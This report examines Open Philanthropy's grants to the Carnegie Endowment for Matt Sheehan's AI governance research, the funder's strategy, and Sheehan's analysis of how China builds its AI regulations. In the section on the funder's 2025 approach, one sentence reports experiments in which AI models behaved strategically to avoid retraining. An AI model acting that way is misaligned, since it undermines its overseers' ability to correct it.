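# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Carnegie Endowment for research on AI governance

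## The two grants and where the money went

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaking organisation, has recommended two grants to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, for research on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The first grant was $597,717 in March 2022 and the second was $443,732 in April 2025, for a total of $1,041,449. Both support a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie scholar who works mainly on China. The published explanation of each grant is only a few sentences long, so most of the public information about the money comes from Carnegie's accounts and donor lists.

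### The funder, the think tank and the researcher

Open Philanthropy both advises wealthy donors and makes grants itself. Its fields include global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", the category that covers both Carnegie grants. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect the growing number of other donors it works with. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

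In the grant records, "recommended" means that Open Philanthropy's staff investigated a possible grant and advised that someone make it. A legally separate body then awards the money. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, that body is most often the Good Ventures Foundation. It can also be a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts) or one of Open Philanthropy's own affiliates. When Good Ventures is the funder, it probably follows the advice, since it has described itself as having no full-time staff and relying on the research of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. This arrangement can make a grant hard to trace, because the recipient may record the money under the name of Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or some third party.

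Carnegie is the much older organisation. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie created it in 1910 to help the world avoid international conflict, and by 2022 it had more than 150 scholars in twenty countries, with centres in places including Europe, India and the Middle East. Its funding comes partly from its endowment and partly from gifts. One regular donor, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, is a separate foundation despite its name. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president when Carnegie received the first grant. Carnegie has since named Avril Haines as its eleventh president, starting on September 28, 2026. Carnegie organises its research into programmes. Sheehan belongs to the Asia Program, while the Technology and International Affairs Program hosts much of Carnegie's other work on AI.

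Sheehan came to AI policy through journalism. According to Sheehan's own account in *About Matt*, this career began in China, where Sheehan lived and worked from 2010 to 2016, partly as the World Post's first China correspondent. Sheehan next led research on Chinese technology as a fellow at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, and then wrote *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019), a book on the ties between China and California. Sheehan reads, writes and speaks Mandarin, which matters for a project that depends on Chinese regulatory documents.

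Carnegie counted Sheehan among its new scholars of 2022, the year of the first grant. Open Philanthropy was therefore backing someone who had a record on the subject but had only recently joined Carnegie. The public record does not show whether Carnegie would have appointed Sheehan without the money.

### The two awards

Open Philanthropy published two sentences about the first grant. One gives the amount, the two-year term, the topic and Sheehan's name, and the other assigns the grant to the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Neither includes a budget, a list of planned papers or an account of how the proposal arose.

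The record of the second grant, Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025), is slightly more detailed. Like the first, the grant supports a project of Sheehan's for two years, but this record also includes the purpose, which is research on "the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies". The 2022 text did not mention frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models. Good Ventures very likely paid for the grant, since it is listed on Good Ventures' website.

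The second grant also came by a different route, through an open request for proposals. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* listed six eligible subjects: technical AI governance, policy development, frontier company policy, international AI governance, law, and strategic analysis. Applicants began with a short expression of interest, and could ask for money for research projects, training or mentorship, general support of an existing organisation, or something else. Open Philanthropy added that successful applicants would not necessarily get their money from Good Ventures, because more than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about opportunities of this kind.

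Anyone could apply, but the request limited the topics. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, excludes AI governance work unless it is likely to be highly relevant to global catastrophic risks. It asks for proposals that deal with the effects of "transformative AI", its term for AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Judging by the grant's purpose line, Carnegie's project fits two of the request's six subjects, international governance and frontier company policy. If the same exclusion was in place when Carnegie applied, Open Philanthropy's staff must also have thought the work relevant to catastrophic risk, though the grant record contains no such argument.

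Counting from the award dates, the first term ended around March 2024, about thirteen months before the second award. The gap is hard to interpret because Carnegie may have spent the first grant more slowly than planned, or funded the project from other sources for a year, and award dates only roughly indicate when a term starts. The second term should run to about April 2027. As of December 2026, no third AI grant to Carnegie is on record.

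### Where Carnegie booked the money

The first grant shows up most clearly in the Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). The report lists "Open Philanthropy Project", an older form of the name, among donors of $550,000 to $999,999, and gives the Asia Program as the only part of Carnegie that benefited.

That entry also indicates when the money arrived. The list covers cash that Carnegie received between July 1, 2021 and June 30, 2022, and excludes pledges. If Open Philanthropy had paid the grant in two equal yearly installments of about $299,000, one installment would have put it a band lower. So at least $550,000, or 92 percent of the grant, seems to have arrived within about four months of the award, unless the Asia Program received other Open Philanthropy money that year, and there is no sign that it did.

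Elsewhere in the report, Carnegie thanked "a major U.S. foundation" for a large grant to the Asia Program to study how AI is developing in China, where Chinese technology policy is heading, and what part technology plays in the country's political economy. Carnegie described Sheehan's research there in almost identical words. Open Philanthropy is the obvious candidate, but the match doesn't prove it, because the Ford Foundation also funded the Asia Program that year, with a gift of between $1 million and $2 million shared among four recipients within Carnegie. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, it classified the work under risks from advanced AI, while Carnegie presented the same work to its supporters as research on Chinese technology and politics.

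Carnegie received the money while the programme was growing. In 2022 it described a "major buildout" of its research on technology in Asia, with Sheehan covering China and Kenji Kushida covering Japan. In 2024 it counted four scholars in the programme with expertise in technology regulation or innovation, after adding Elina Noor for Southeast Asia and Michael R. Nelson for the United States, Korea and Taiwan. Open Philanthropy's grant supported one part of this expansion, which had several sponsors. Corporate donors, for example, paid for one of Kushida's projects.

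It was a project grant, meaning money for a named piece of work, which was also the normal kind of gift at Carnegie. In fiscal 2022, about 84 percent of the $33.8 million in financial contributions that Carnegie recorded came with donor restrictions. Accountants record such money separately until the recipient meets the donor's conditions, usually by doing the work or reaching an agreed date, so a grant can remain listed as restricted well after the cash arrives.

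The donor list in the Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report* (2024), which covers cash received between July 2023 and June 2024, includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures, although the first grant's term ran through most of that period. If Carnegie had nearly all the money by mid-2022, little or nothing was left to pay, and the omission shows only that no new cash arrived under either name. If Carnegie received the second grant as promptly, it belongs to fiscal 2025, which ended in June of that year. Given Sheehan's post, the second grant probably went to the Asia Program as well.

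Open Philanthropy also appears on a third list, the donor page of the Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs Program*, without a date or an amount. The entry could mean that some of the AI money went to that programme, but it is at least as likely to refer to an older grant. The page still lists Facebook and Twitter under the names those companies dropped in 2021 and 2023, and Open Philanthropy had funded Carnegie well before Sheehan's project. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2015) records a $100,000 grant for work on India and China. A later grant, which Good Ventures lists without a date, provided $613,380 over three years for a study of how people in China and India saw the risks of new biotechnology, a subject that would fit a technology programme.

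Open Philanthropy also recommended $322,000 over 18 months for Carnegie research on alternative proteins and US national security. That grant is part of the funder's farm animal welfare work and is not counted in the AI total.

### How large the grants are

The first grant averages about $299,000 a year over its two years, or roughly 0.8 percent of Carnegie's $37.6 million in operating expenses in fiscal 2022. The second averages about $222,000 a year, a quarter less. Carnegie's operating expenses had grown by a third, to $49.9 million, in fiscal 2024, the last full fiscal year before the second award, so that grant's annual share was about 0.4 percent. The second grant was also less than 0.05 percent of what the funder directed in 2025.

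The grants are too small to give Open Philanthropy much financial influence over Carnegie as a whole, but they matter far more to a single project. A few hundred thousand dollars a year could plausibly pay for a senior researcher with some help and travel, though neither grant record includes a breakdown of costs. Carnegie did not link any other donor's money to Sheehan's project by name in either annual report.

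Open Philanthropy is not the main source of the Carnegie Endowment's AI funding. In its 2024 report, Carnegie credited several other donors with supporting its AI work, and two companies that build frontier models gave to its technology programme that year.

| Donor, fiscal 2024 | Sum or band | Part of Carnegie | Use that Carnegie stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1 million | Technology and International Affairs Program | Initiatives and dialogues on the global policy implications of AI |
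| Tides Foundation | $1,000,000 to $1,999,999 | Technology and International Affairs Program | The same initiatives and dialogues |
| Google | $550,000 to $999,999 | Technology and International Affairs Program; Corporate Circle | None |
| OpenAI | $100,000 to $249,999 | Technology and International Affairs Program | None |
| Schmidt Futures | $25,000 to $99,999 | Asia Program | Unofficial US-China dialogue on AI |

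The bands cover all the cash a donor paid in that year, so they don't show exactly how much went to AI, and the Google and OpenAI money may have gone partly or wholly to other subjects. Even so, the McGovern gift alone nearly equals the two Open Philanthropy grants combined. Other foundations have paid for narrower work. The Packard Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* page lists a one-year, $200,000 grant from 2025 for research on what AI means for democracy.

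Most of this money went to the technology programme. Schmidt Futures is the only donor in the table that gave to Sheehan's own programme. It gave less than $100,000 that year, when Open Philanthropy's first grant term was ending and the second grant had not yet come.

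## Why Open Philanthropy pays established think tanks

The brief grant records from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures don't include a reason for choosing Carnegie. Open Philanthropy has written at length about its AI policy funding in general, and the reasons it gives there are plausible grounds for funding a think tank like Carnegie. It doesn't discuss the two grants in those statements, so applying them to Sheehan's project is an inference.

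### The 2020 strategy

Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's program director for AI governance and policy, set out its approach in a 2020 blog post, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which began with a story about nuclear weapons. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation (not the Carnegie Endowment) paid for a task force on preventing proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie Corporation's president arranged for them to brief senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the two senators introduced legislation that Carter had helped to draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

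Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology well can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and did not argue that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. But the story also suggests that a funder might hope to affect policy by paying specialists at a think tank who can reach lawmakers when lawmakers need a plan.

Open Philanthropy's own interest was in transformative AI, especially the catastrophes it might cause. AI can be transformative without having general or superhuman intelligence. In one scenario, which Muehlhauser considered very unlikely, narrow systems that automated parts of American and Russian nuclear command would qualify if they caused a large nuclear war.

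Open Philanthropy had difficulty choosing "intermediate goals", meaning nearer changes that would make a good outcome more likely. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might ease political conflict through economic growth, or leave too little time to prepare safeguards. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

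In a footnote, Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit, even though it is still twice as likely to help as to harm. Open Philanthropy accepts that many of its grants will achieve nothing because it hopes a few great successes will make up for them, but a grant that could do harm is harder to justify.

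Open Philanthropy therefore put much of its effort into learning which goals were worth pursuing. It also paid for research and advocacy on the few goals it already believed in, such as better ways to verify that advanced systems are reliable. The rest went to scholarships and other help for people entering the field, and to training and advice for governments and companies. Sheehan's project seems to combine research on which goals to pursue with advice to governments. For instance, it is hard to judge whether American regulation would give China an advantage without knowing how China regulates its own companies.

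Muehlhauser acknowledged that few people in AI governance shared this focus on transformative AI. Much of the money would go to more immediate problems, and grantees didn't need to be interested in transformative AI. That makes a grant to a China specialist at a foreign policy think tank much less surprising. Muehlhauser's examples of helpful work included a 2020 publication from MacroPolo, Sheehan's former employer, though he doesn't mention Sheehan in the post.

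The form of the grant also had precedent. Muehlhauser listed 37 earlier grants made at least partly for AI governance. Nine of them went to four established institutions: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, RAND and the Wilson Center. Five of those nine funded a named researcher's work, as the Carnegie grants later did.

### What had changed by 2025

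By the time of the second grant, Open Philanthropy had a clearer idea of what to fund. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote that AI had advanced quickly and that more experts now took its worst risks seriously. Researchers had also begun to see some of the predicted problems in experiments, including models that behaved strategically to avoid retraining. Open Philanthropy now divided its work into making AI capabilities more visible, developing safeguards, and building up the field. The safeguards category included research on international coordination and think tanks, which Berger and Oehlsen described as "institutional homes" for safety and security researchers.

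They also thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. This goal is somewhat at odds with seeking international cooperation, but a funder that wants both can clearly use someone who can explain what the Chinese government is doing.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* comes closest to explaining the 2025 grant, because the grant came through that programme. Its section on international governance invites work on multilateral arrangements and on cooperation between leading states. The funder generally preferred research projects at established institutions, such as think tanks, that could help plan the work and distribute the results. It also wanted projects led by someone with a good research record, and it set a higher standard for general support, which the recipient may spend as it likes. A project led by Sheehan at Carnegie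 fits this description well.

In October 2024, staff raised the standard for new applications because they couldn't keep up with the number arriving, so Carnegie may have faced stiffer competition if it applied after that. The request closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving has since moved staff time towards finding gaps in the field itself, and hasn't decided when to issue another request of this kind.

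### What the funder gains and gives up

A new AI safety organisation could hire a China specialist like Sheehan, but it would struggle to match Carnegie's connections with officials, companies and outside experts. In 2024, Carnegie held workshops on AI for officials from California, Colorado, Maryland and Utah. It brought companies and civil society groups together to produce a joint paper on the open release of AI models, and its scholars worked with officials on permanently basing scientific assessments of AI risk at the UN. Its Asia scholars also continued unofficial talks between Chinese and American AI experts.

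Talks of that kind, known as Track 2 dialogues, depend heavily on reputation, since institutions on both sides must be willing to take part. Carnegie has worked in Beijing for many years, and a few hundred thousand dollars a year could not have built its relationships there from nothing. Its China centre is now registered in Singapore, but Carnegie scholars still met colleagues from Tsinghua University in Beijing for a Track 2 dialogue in September 2024.

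In return, Open Philanthropy gives up much of its control over the agenda. Carnegie's interest in AI extends well beyond catastrophic risk. Its workshops for state officials covered bias, misinformation and automation, and its Africa Program helped to host a round table on inclusive AI. A project grant limits this loss of control by tying the money to one subject. Even so, Sheehan might conclude that the most important questions in Chinese AI policy have little to do with catastrophic risk.

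A funder can more easily accept losing control over research when it doesn't know whether a policy would do good or harm, because it can benefit from a researcher who might prove it wrong. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given its early grantees a lot of freedom and regarded the resulting disagreements as a strength.

### How the Carnegie grants compare

Open Philanthropy has paid other institutions for AI governance work on very different scales.

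| Recipient | Sum | Term | Average per year | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie, 2022 | $597,717 | 2 years | $299,000 | Sheehan's project |
| Carnegie, 2025 | $443,732 | 2 years | $222,000 | Sheehan's project |
| CNAS, planning grant | $24,350 | Not stated | – | Exploring possible projects |
| CNAS, main grant | $5,149,398 | 3 years | $1,716,000 | AI policy and governance |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation, 2024 | $300,000 | Not stated | – | Global AI Risks Initiative |
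| Georgetown University, 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | $11,000,000 | Launching a new think tank |

Open Philanthropy funded CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, in steps. It first recommended a small planning grant, which let CNAS look for suitable projects before either side committed to a large grant. Open Philanthropy originally listed the main grant as $4,816,710, and the higher figure in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* reflects an April 2024 update. That increase of about $333,000 was more than Carnegie received per year from its first grant, and CNAS's yearly average is almost six times Carnegie's.

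The Canadian grant is closer to Carnegie's in size and subject. It supports a project to encourage international cooperation on global-scale risks from AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, an aggregator's copy of the grant record. The project's stated aim is closer to Open Philanthropy's own concerns than a study of Chinese regulation is.

Open Philanthropy chose to create a new institution at Georgetown, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its grant page, *Georgetown University*, contains the full argument that the Carnegie records lack. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials too often equated technological superiority with safety, and so neglected accidents and arms races. Its case for CSET as the remedy depended heavily on the centre's first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence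 community's research agency. Open Philanthropy believed Matheny broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Helen Toner, a member of the founding team, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy.

A grant to start a new organisation can secure this kind of agreement about priorities, which Open Philanthropy can't expect from a century-old think tank, but it carries other risks. Open Philanthropy expected CSET, as a new organisation, to run into unforeseen problems, and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He eventually did, and was leading RAND by October 2023. Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and provoke harmful regulation.

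Open Philanthropy still increased its commitment to CSET, giving another $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $38.9 million more in general support that August. With the earlier grant, these come to about $102 million, or 98 times the Carnegie total. In its later request for proposals, Open Philanthropy generally discouraged applicants from founding organisations with broad aims. That may only reflect the limits of an open call, but it left existing institutions as the natural place for a project like Sheehan's.

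### Holden Karnofsky's move to Carnegie

Some of the clearest evidence of Carnegie's appeal comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who became a visiting scholar at Carnegie in April 2024. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that Carnegie wanted to pay more attention to AI risk and that its president, Cuéllar, took the biggest risks seriously. He named Sheehan among the scholars already working there and called China's AI ecosystem "an especially crucial topic in my view". He also wanted to reach people outside his usual circle who understood international affairs. These were one person's reasons for taking a job, two years after the first grant, but they closely match the general case for funding an established think tank.

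He also left Open Philanthropy because he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his part in funding decisions, especially given his marriage to Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. The new post gave him no authority over grants, and there is no public sign that a grant paid for it. It was at Carnegie California, a different part of the organisation from Sheehan's.

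A commenter on the announcement argued that the conflict of interest would be more alarming if Karnofsky influenced national policy, since he might be among those who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to sell all her shares, which carried important voting rights, and that selling them wouldn't make him impartial. He expected the policies he favoured to reduce the value of the shares, if they had any effect, and left readers to weigh his arguments with the conflict in mind. Carnegie disclosed the marriage and his financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI on its *Holden Karnofsky* page.

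Karnofsky's main subject at Carnegie was the if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, as a December 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper explains, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay deployment if necessary. Karnofsky had already recommended these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. His last article at Carnegie, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (December 16, 2024), argued for introducing safety measures early and improving them through use.

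The next month he joined Anthropic, where his wife was president. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI safety strategy*, reported that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page describes his Carnegie writing as a study of the principles behind voluntary commitments such as this. He had been open about the conflict, and had written that voluntary commitments were not enough without regulation. But his readers in 2024 could allow only for the marriage, because he had not yet taken the job.

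Berger and Oehlsen later named Carnegie among the organisations that had developed the if-then approach. They listed this work among valuable projects, some of which Open Philanthropy had funded, but did not say whether Open Philanthropy had paid for Carnegie's part.

### The dispute over influence

Open Philanthropy says openly that it wants to affect policy. In 2020, Muehlhauser wrote that it supported "practice and influence" as well as research, so that governments and companies would adopt good ideas. Its critics object to its methods and to how many places it reaches at once.

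In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working with them on AI or a closely related issue. Critics feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would constrain AI companies. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarised the findings, described the influence as covert and stressed Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

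The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Examiner also reported that Matheny had told RAND staff that their analyses had informed new export controls.

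Carnegie's case is milder, because a scholar who publishes research has less direct power than an aide who may help to write a bill. Lazzaro doesn't mention Carnegie. Sheehan's work appears under Sheehan's name, and Carnegie publishes a list of its donors. The concern about a network still applies to some extent, because if the same funder pays for a senator's aide and for several of the institutions that advise the aide, their agreement may look more independent than it is.

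Open Philanthropy responds that its grantees disagree with it and with one another. Its AI staff say they spend almost no time promoting particular policies, and that some grantees argue for rules that nearly all the leading AI companies oppose. Berger and Oehlsen gave the example of two groups it had funded to study biological weapons. One found that AI models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while RAND found that current models didn't substantially raise the risk of an attack. These differing results are good evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't pay for particular conclusions. But both groups were studying whether AI makes biological attacks easier, the sort of question Open Philanthropy most wants answered.

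Under the policy on the Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* page, donors may not approve drafts, select a project's participants, or influence its findings and recommendations. Carnegie also refuses anything that resembles payment for a service. If Carnegie follows this policy, Open Philanthropy can't dictate what Sheehan concludes about China. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy has tried.

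The rule protects much less against funders choosing which questions researchers study, because it doesn't mention the choice of subject. Donors have plenty of room to affect that choice. In fiscal 2024, 94 percent of the Carnegie Endowment's $54.6 million in financial contributions came with donor restrictions, though this figure overstates donors' control over research topics because some restrictions concern only timing or the endowment fund.

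Open Philanthropy could shape the question at several points in the 2025 round. It published the list of subjects and chose among the proposals. Applicants who advanced discussed their plans with a grant investigator and could revise them before an award. The ban on selecting participants matters little here, because Open Philanthropy helped decide which Carnegie scholar's work would grow when it backed a proposal that Sheehan led.

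Sheehan may have added frontier AI companies to the project in 2025 to fit the available funding, or out of independent interest as they grew more important in China and elsewhere. The grant records don't show which. But Sheehan had studied Chinese technology for years before Open Philanthropy paid for any of the work at Carnegie, so the money probably had more effect on how much of this research Carnegie could do than on its basic subject.

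## Sheehan's research on how China governs AI

During the first grant's two-year term, Sheehan wrote two long papers on how China makes its AI regulations, and Carnegie published them in July 2023 and February 2024. Neither paper names a funder, but their timing and subject fit the grant, which was for work on international AI governance, so it probably paid for at least part of the research.

By 2023 China had some of the world's first binding national rules on AI, and Sheehan thought people abroad rarely took them seriously. Some commentators dismissed the rules as meaningless. Others used them for their own ends. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, for example, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" while announcing plans for American regulation. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) set out to explain what the rules required and who had shaped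 them.

### Working backwards from the text

Sheehan calls the method reverse engineering. Sheehan starts with a regulation China has already adopted, splits the text into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one to its source through government documents, state media, academic work and company reports. Knowing where past rules came from should also help analysts spot new ones early.

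China's first major AI regulation has the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" in its title. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that Chinese state media rarely used the phrase until late 2016, when they began to criticise Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao's algorithm chose stories to suit each reader, and ByteDance's founder had just told a business magazine that the app didn't need an editor-in-chief. Until then, the Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for the choice of news. In September 2017 the website of the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, attacked recommendation algorithms in three articles on consecutive days. The following April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.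 This history explains why China regulated recommendation algorithms first, even though they hardly feature in international debates about AI.

Tracing a phrase to an early use doesn't prove that the drafters took it from there, and most of the drafting happens in private. Sheehan filled some gaps by talking to advisers who had worked on the rules. Starting from finished regulations also makes it easy to miss proposals that failed, which could make outside experts look more influential than they are.

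### The policy funnel

Sheehan models the process as a policy funnel with four layers. The first is real-world roots, meaning the economic, political, social and technological conditions that create a need for a rule and limit what regulators can do. The second is Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology, which shape what officials regard as a problem and which solutions they can consider. The third is the "world of ideas", where academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. The fourth is the party and state bureaucracies, where officials turn some of these ideas into regulations. A proposal may move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan says the real process is often ad hoc.

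Sheehan found no sign that Xi had intervened personally in the AI rules, although many outsiders assume that Xi makes every important decision. Xi did intervene in other matters, including a crackdown on private tutoring and the cancellation of a share offering by the financial technology company Ant Group. But state media hadn't described Xi as directing the AI rules, as they often do in other fields, and the rules lacked the hard line typical of Xi's interventions. Many provisions could also be traced to the work of scholars or think tanks. Xi had set general goals, for instance by saying in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but had left the details to others. Sheehan therefore places most of the activity in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies.

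Debate about AI regulation was also unusually open for China. Sheehan suggests this was because the questions were technical and new, and because ministries and state-owned companies hadn't yet built up interests to defend. If he is right, the balance between the layers could change as AI becomes more important to the leadership.

### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

The rules on synthetic media illustrate every stage of the funnel. In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television series, edited to replace one actress's face with another's. The video spread quickly and started an argument about copyright and people's rights over their own likeness. Its maker apologised and removed it within two days. In April a legislative subcommittee proposed banning the use of technology to fake a person's likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao became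 the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC responded in November with hurried rules that banned fake news made with deep learning and required labels on false audio and video.

Ideology played a smaller part with deepfakes than it had with Toutiao. Party leaders readily saw that fabricated videos threatened their control of information. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee included deepfakes in a list of problems for lawmakers and regulators to address by 2025. Sheehan regards this as a success for the CAC, which had worked to bring the issue to the leadership's attention.

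To gather ideas, the CAC had asked an industry alliance in early 2019 to set up a technical committee, where companies, academics and think tanks worked on ways to detect deepfakes. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, had a lot to lose from strict rules because it could use AI-generated content in its games, films and streaming services. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report that called it "amateur and unscientific" to describe all such content as deepfakes. The think tank proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. Its researchers acknowledged the dangers of fraud and misinformation but warned against hasty regulation.

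In January 2022, the CAC published its draft regulation with "deep synthesis" in the title. Such a draft usually starts in one of the CAC's bureaus, which circulates it to the other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC next publishes it for comment and consults the ministries again before finishing the text. More than a hundred outside experts may advise on a single regulation. The CAC and two ministries signed the final version of the deep synthesis regulation on November 25, 2022. It required providers to watermark AI-generated content, visibly label anything that might mislead the public, and remind users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice.

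OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The new rules already covered AI-generated text, but their drafters had been thinking mainly about deepfakes and hadn't foreseen how capable or popular chatbots would become.

Sheehan couldn't establish whether Tencent had pressed the CAC to use its term or the drafters had picked it up on their own. Tencent's report may even have backfired, because regulators adopted its broad definition along with the name, and a rule that began with face-swapping also covered text, images and audio. Regulators may have planned this anyway.

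The evidence of outside influence is stronger for food delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 percent of the market, set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights to meet them. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who had worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to this provision. The government was much less tolerant of workers who organised themselves, and police often detained strike leaders.

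### Narrow rules and a reusable registry

China added a third regulation, on generative AI, in 2023.

| Subject | Draft | Final text | Original concern | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | Algorithms choosing the news | Let users turn recommendations off; avoid unreasonable price discrimination |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | Deepfakes | Label synthetic content; don't produce fake news |
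| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | Chatbots such as ChatGPT | Meet the existing registration duties; the draft also demanded "true and accurate" output |

Sheehan thought other governments could learn from the structure of these rules even if they rejected the censorship. Governments can regulate AI through its training data, its computing power or the results it produces. China's rules cover data and results to some extent, but they mainly regulate AI through its algorithms. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app because each of its algorithms needed a separate one.

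The filings go to the algorithm registry, an online database that began with the 2021 rules. Companies must use it if their algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They describe the algorithm, list the datasets used to train it and submit their own security assessment. The CAC publishes a small part of this information. Officials understood little of the filings at first, and at one early meeting ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language. But the CAC could reuse the registry for each new regulation, add questions and gain experience without building another system.

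Sheehan identified two possible origins for the idea. A Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, called for such a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Later, an expert advising the CAC pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which helps citizens oversee their government. The Chinese registry is mostly a tool for the government to oversee companies.

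In 2023 the registry became stricter without any formal change to the process. Regulators began to accept generative AI models only once they were satisfied that the models were safe, which made registration more like licensing. That October a standards body proposed specific tests. Objectionable material would have to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and a model would have to answer more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts acceptably. An analyst who read only the regulations would have missed this change, so reverse engineering works best when analysts also follow what officials do after a rule takes effect.

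Each regulation covers a fairly narrow group of applications, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which tries to cover AI in general. If a rule proves inadequate, Chinese regulators issue another. Companies may find this confusing, but officials can see what works before going further. Sheehan expected the narrow rules to lead to a national AI law, much as earlier internet rules had led to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, but the government later delayed that plan.

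The generative AI regulation changed a great deal between the draft and the final text. Sheehan had planned a third paper on it, and a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Sheehan and Scott Singer gives a shorter account. The April 2023 draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which was practically impossible. Chinese scholars held round tables and proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released that July, was still burdensome but included many of the scholars' suggestions. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

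Singer and Sheehan believe that economic conditions and Chinese leaders' view of the country's technology also helped soften the rules. In their account, leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when they feel behind. In 2021, when the party was cracking down on technology companies, the economy grew by 8.4 percent. In 2022, growth fell to 3.1 percent, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. Officials therefore already had reasons to relax the draft when critics objected to it.

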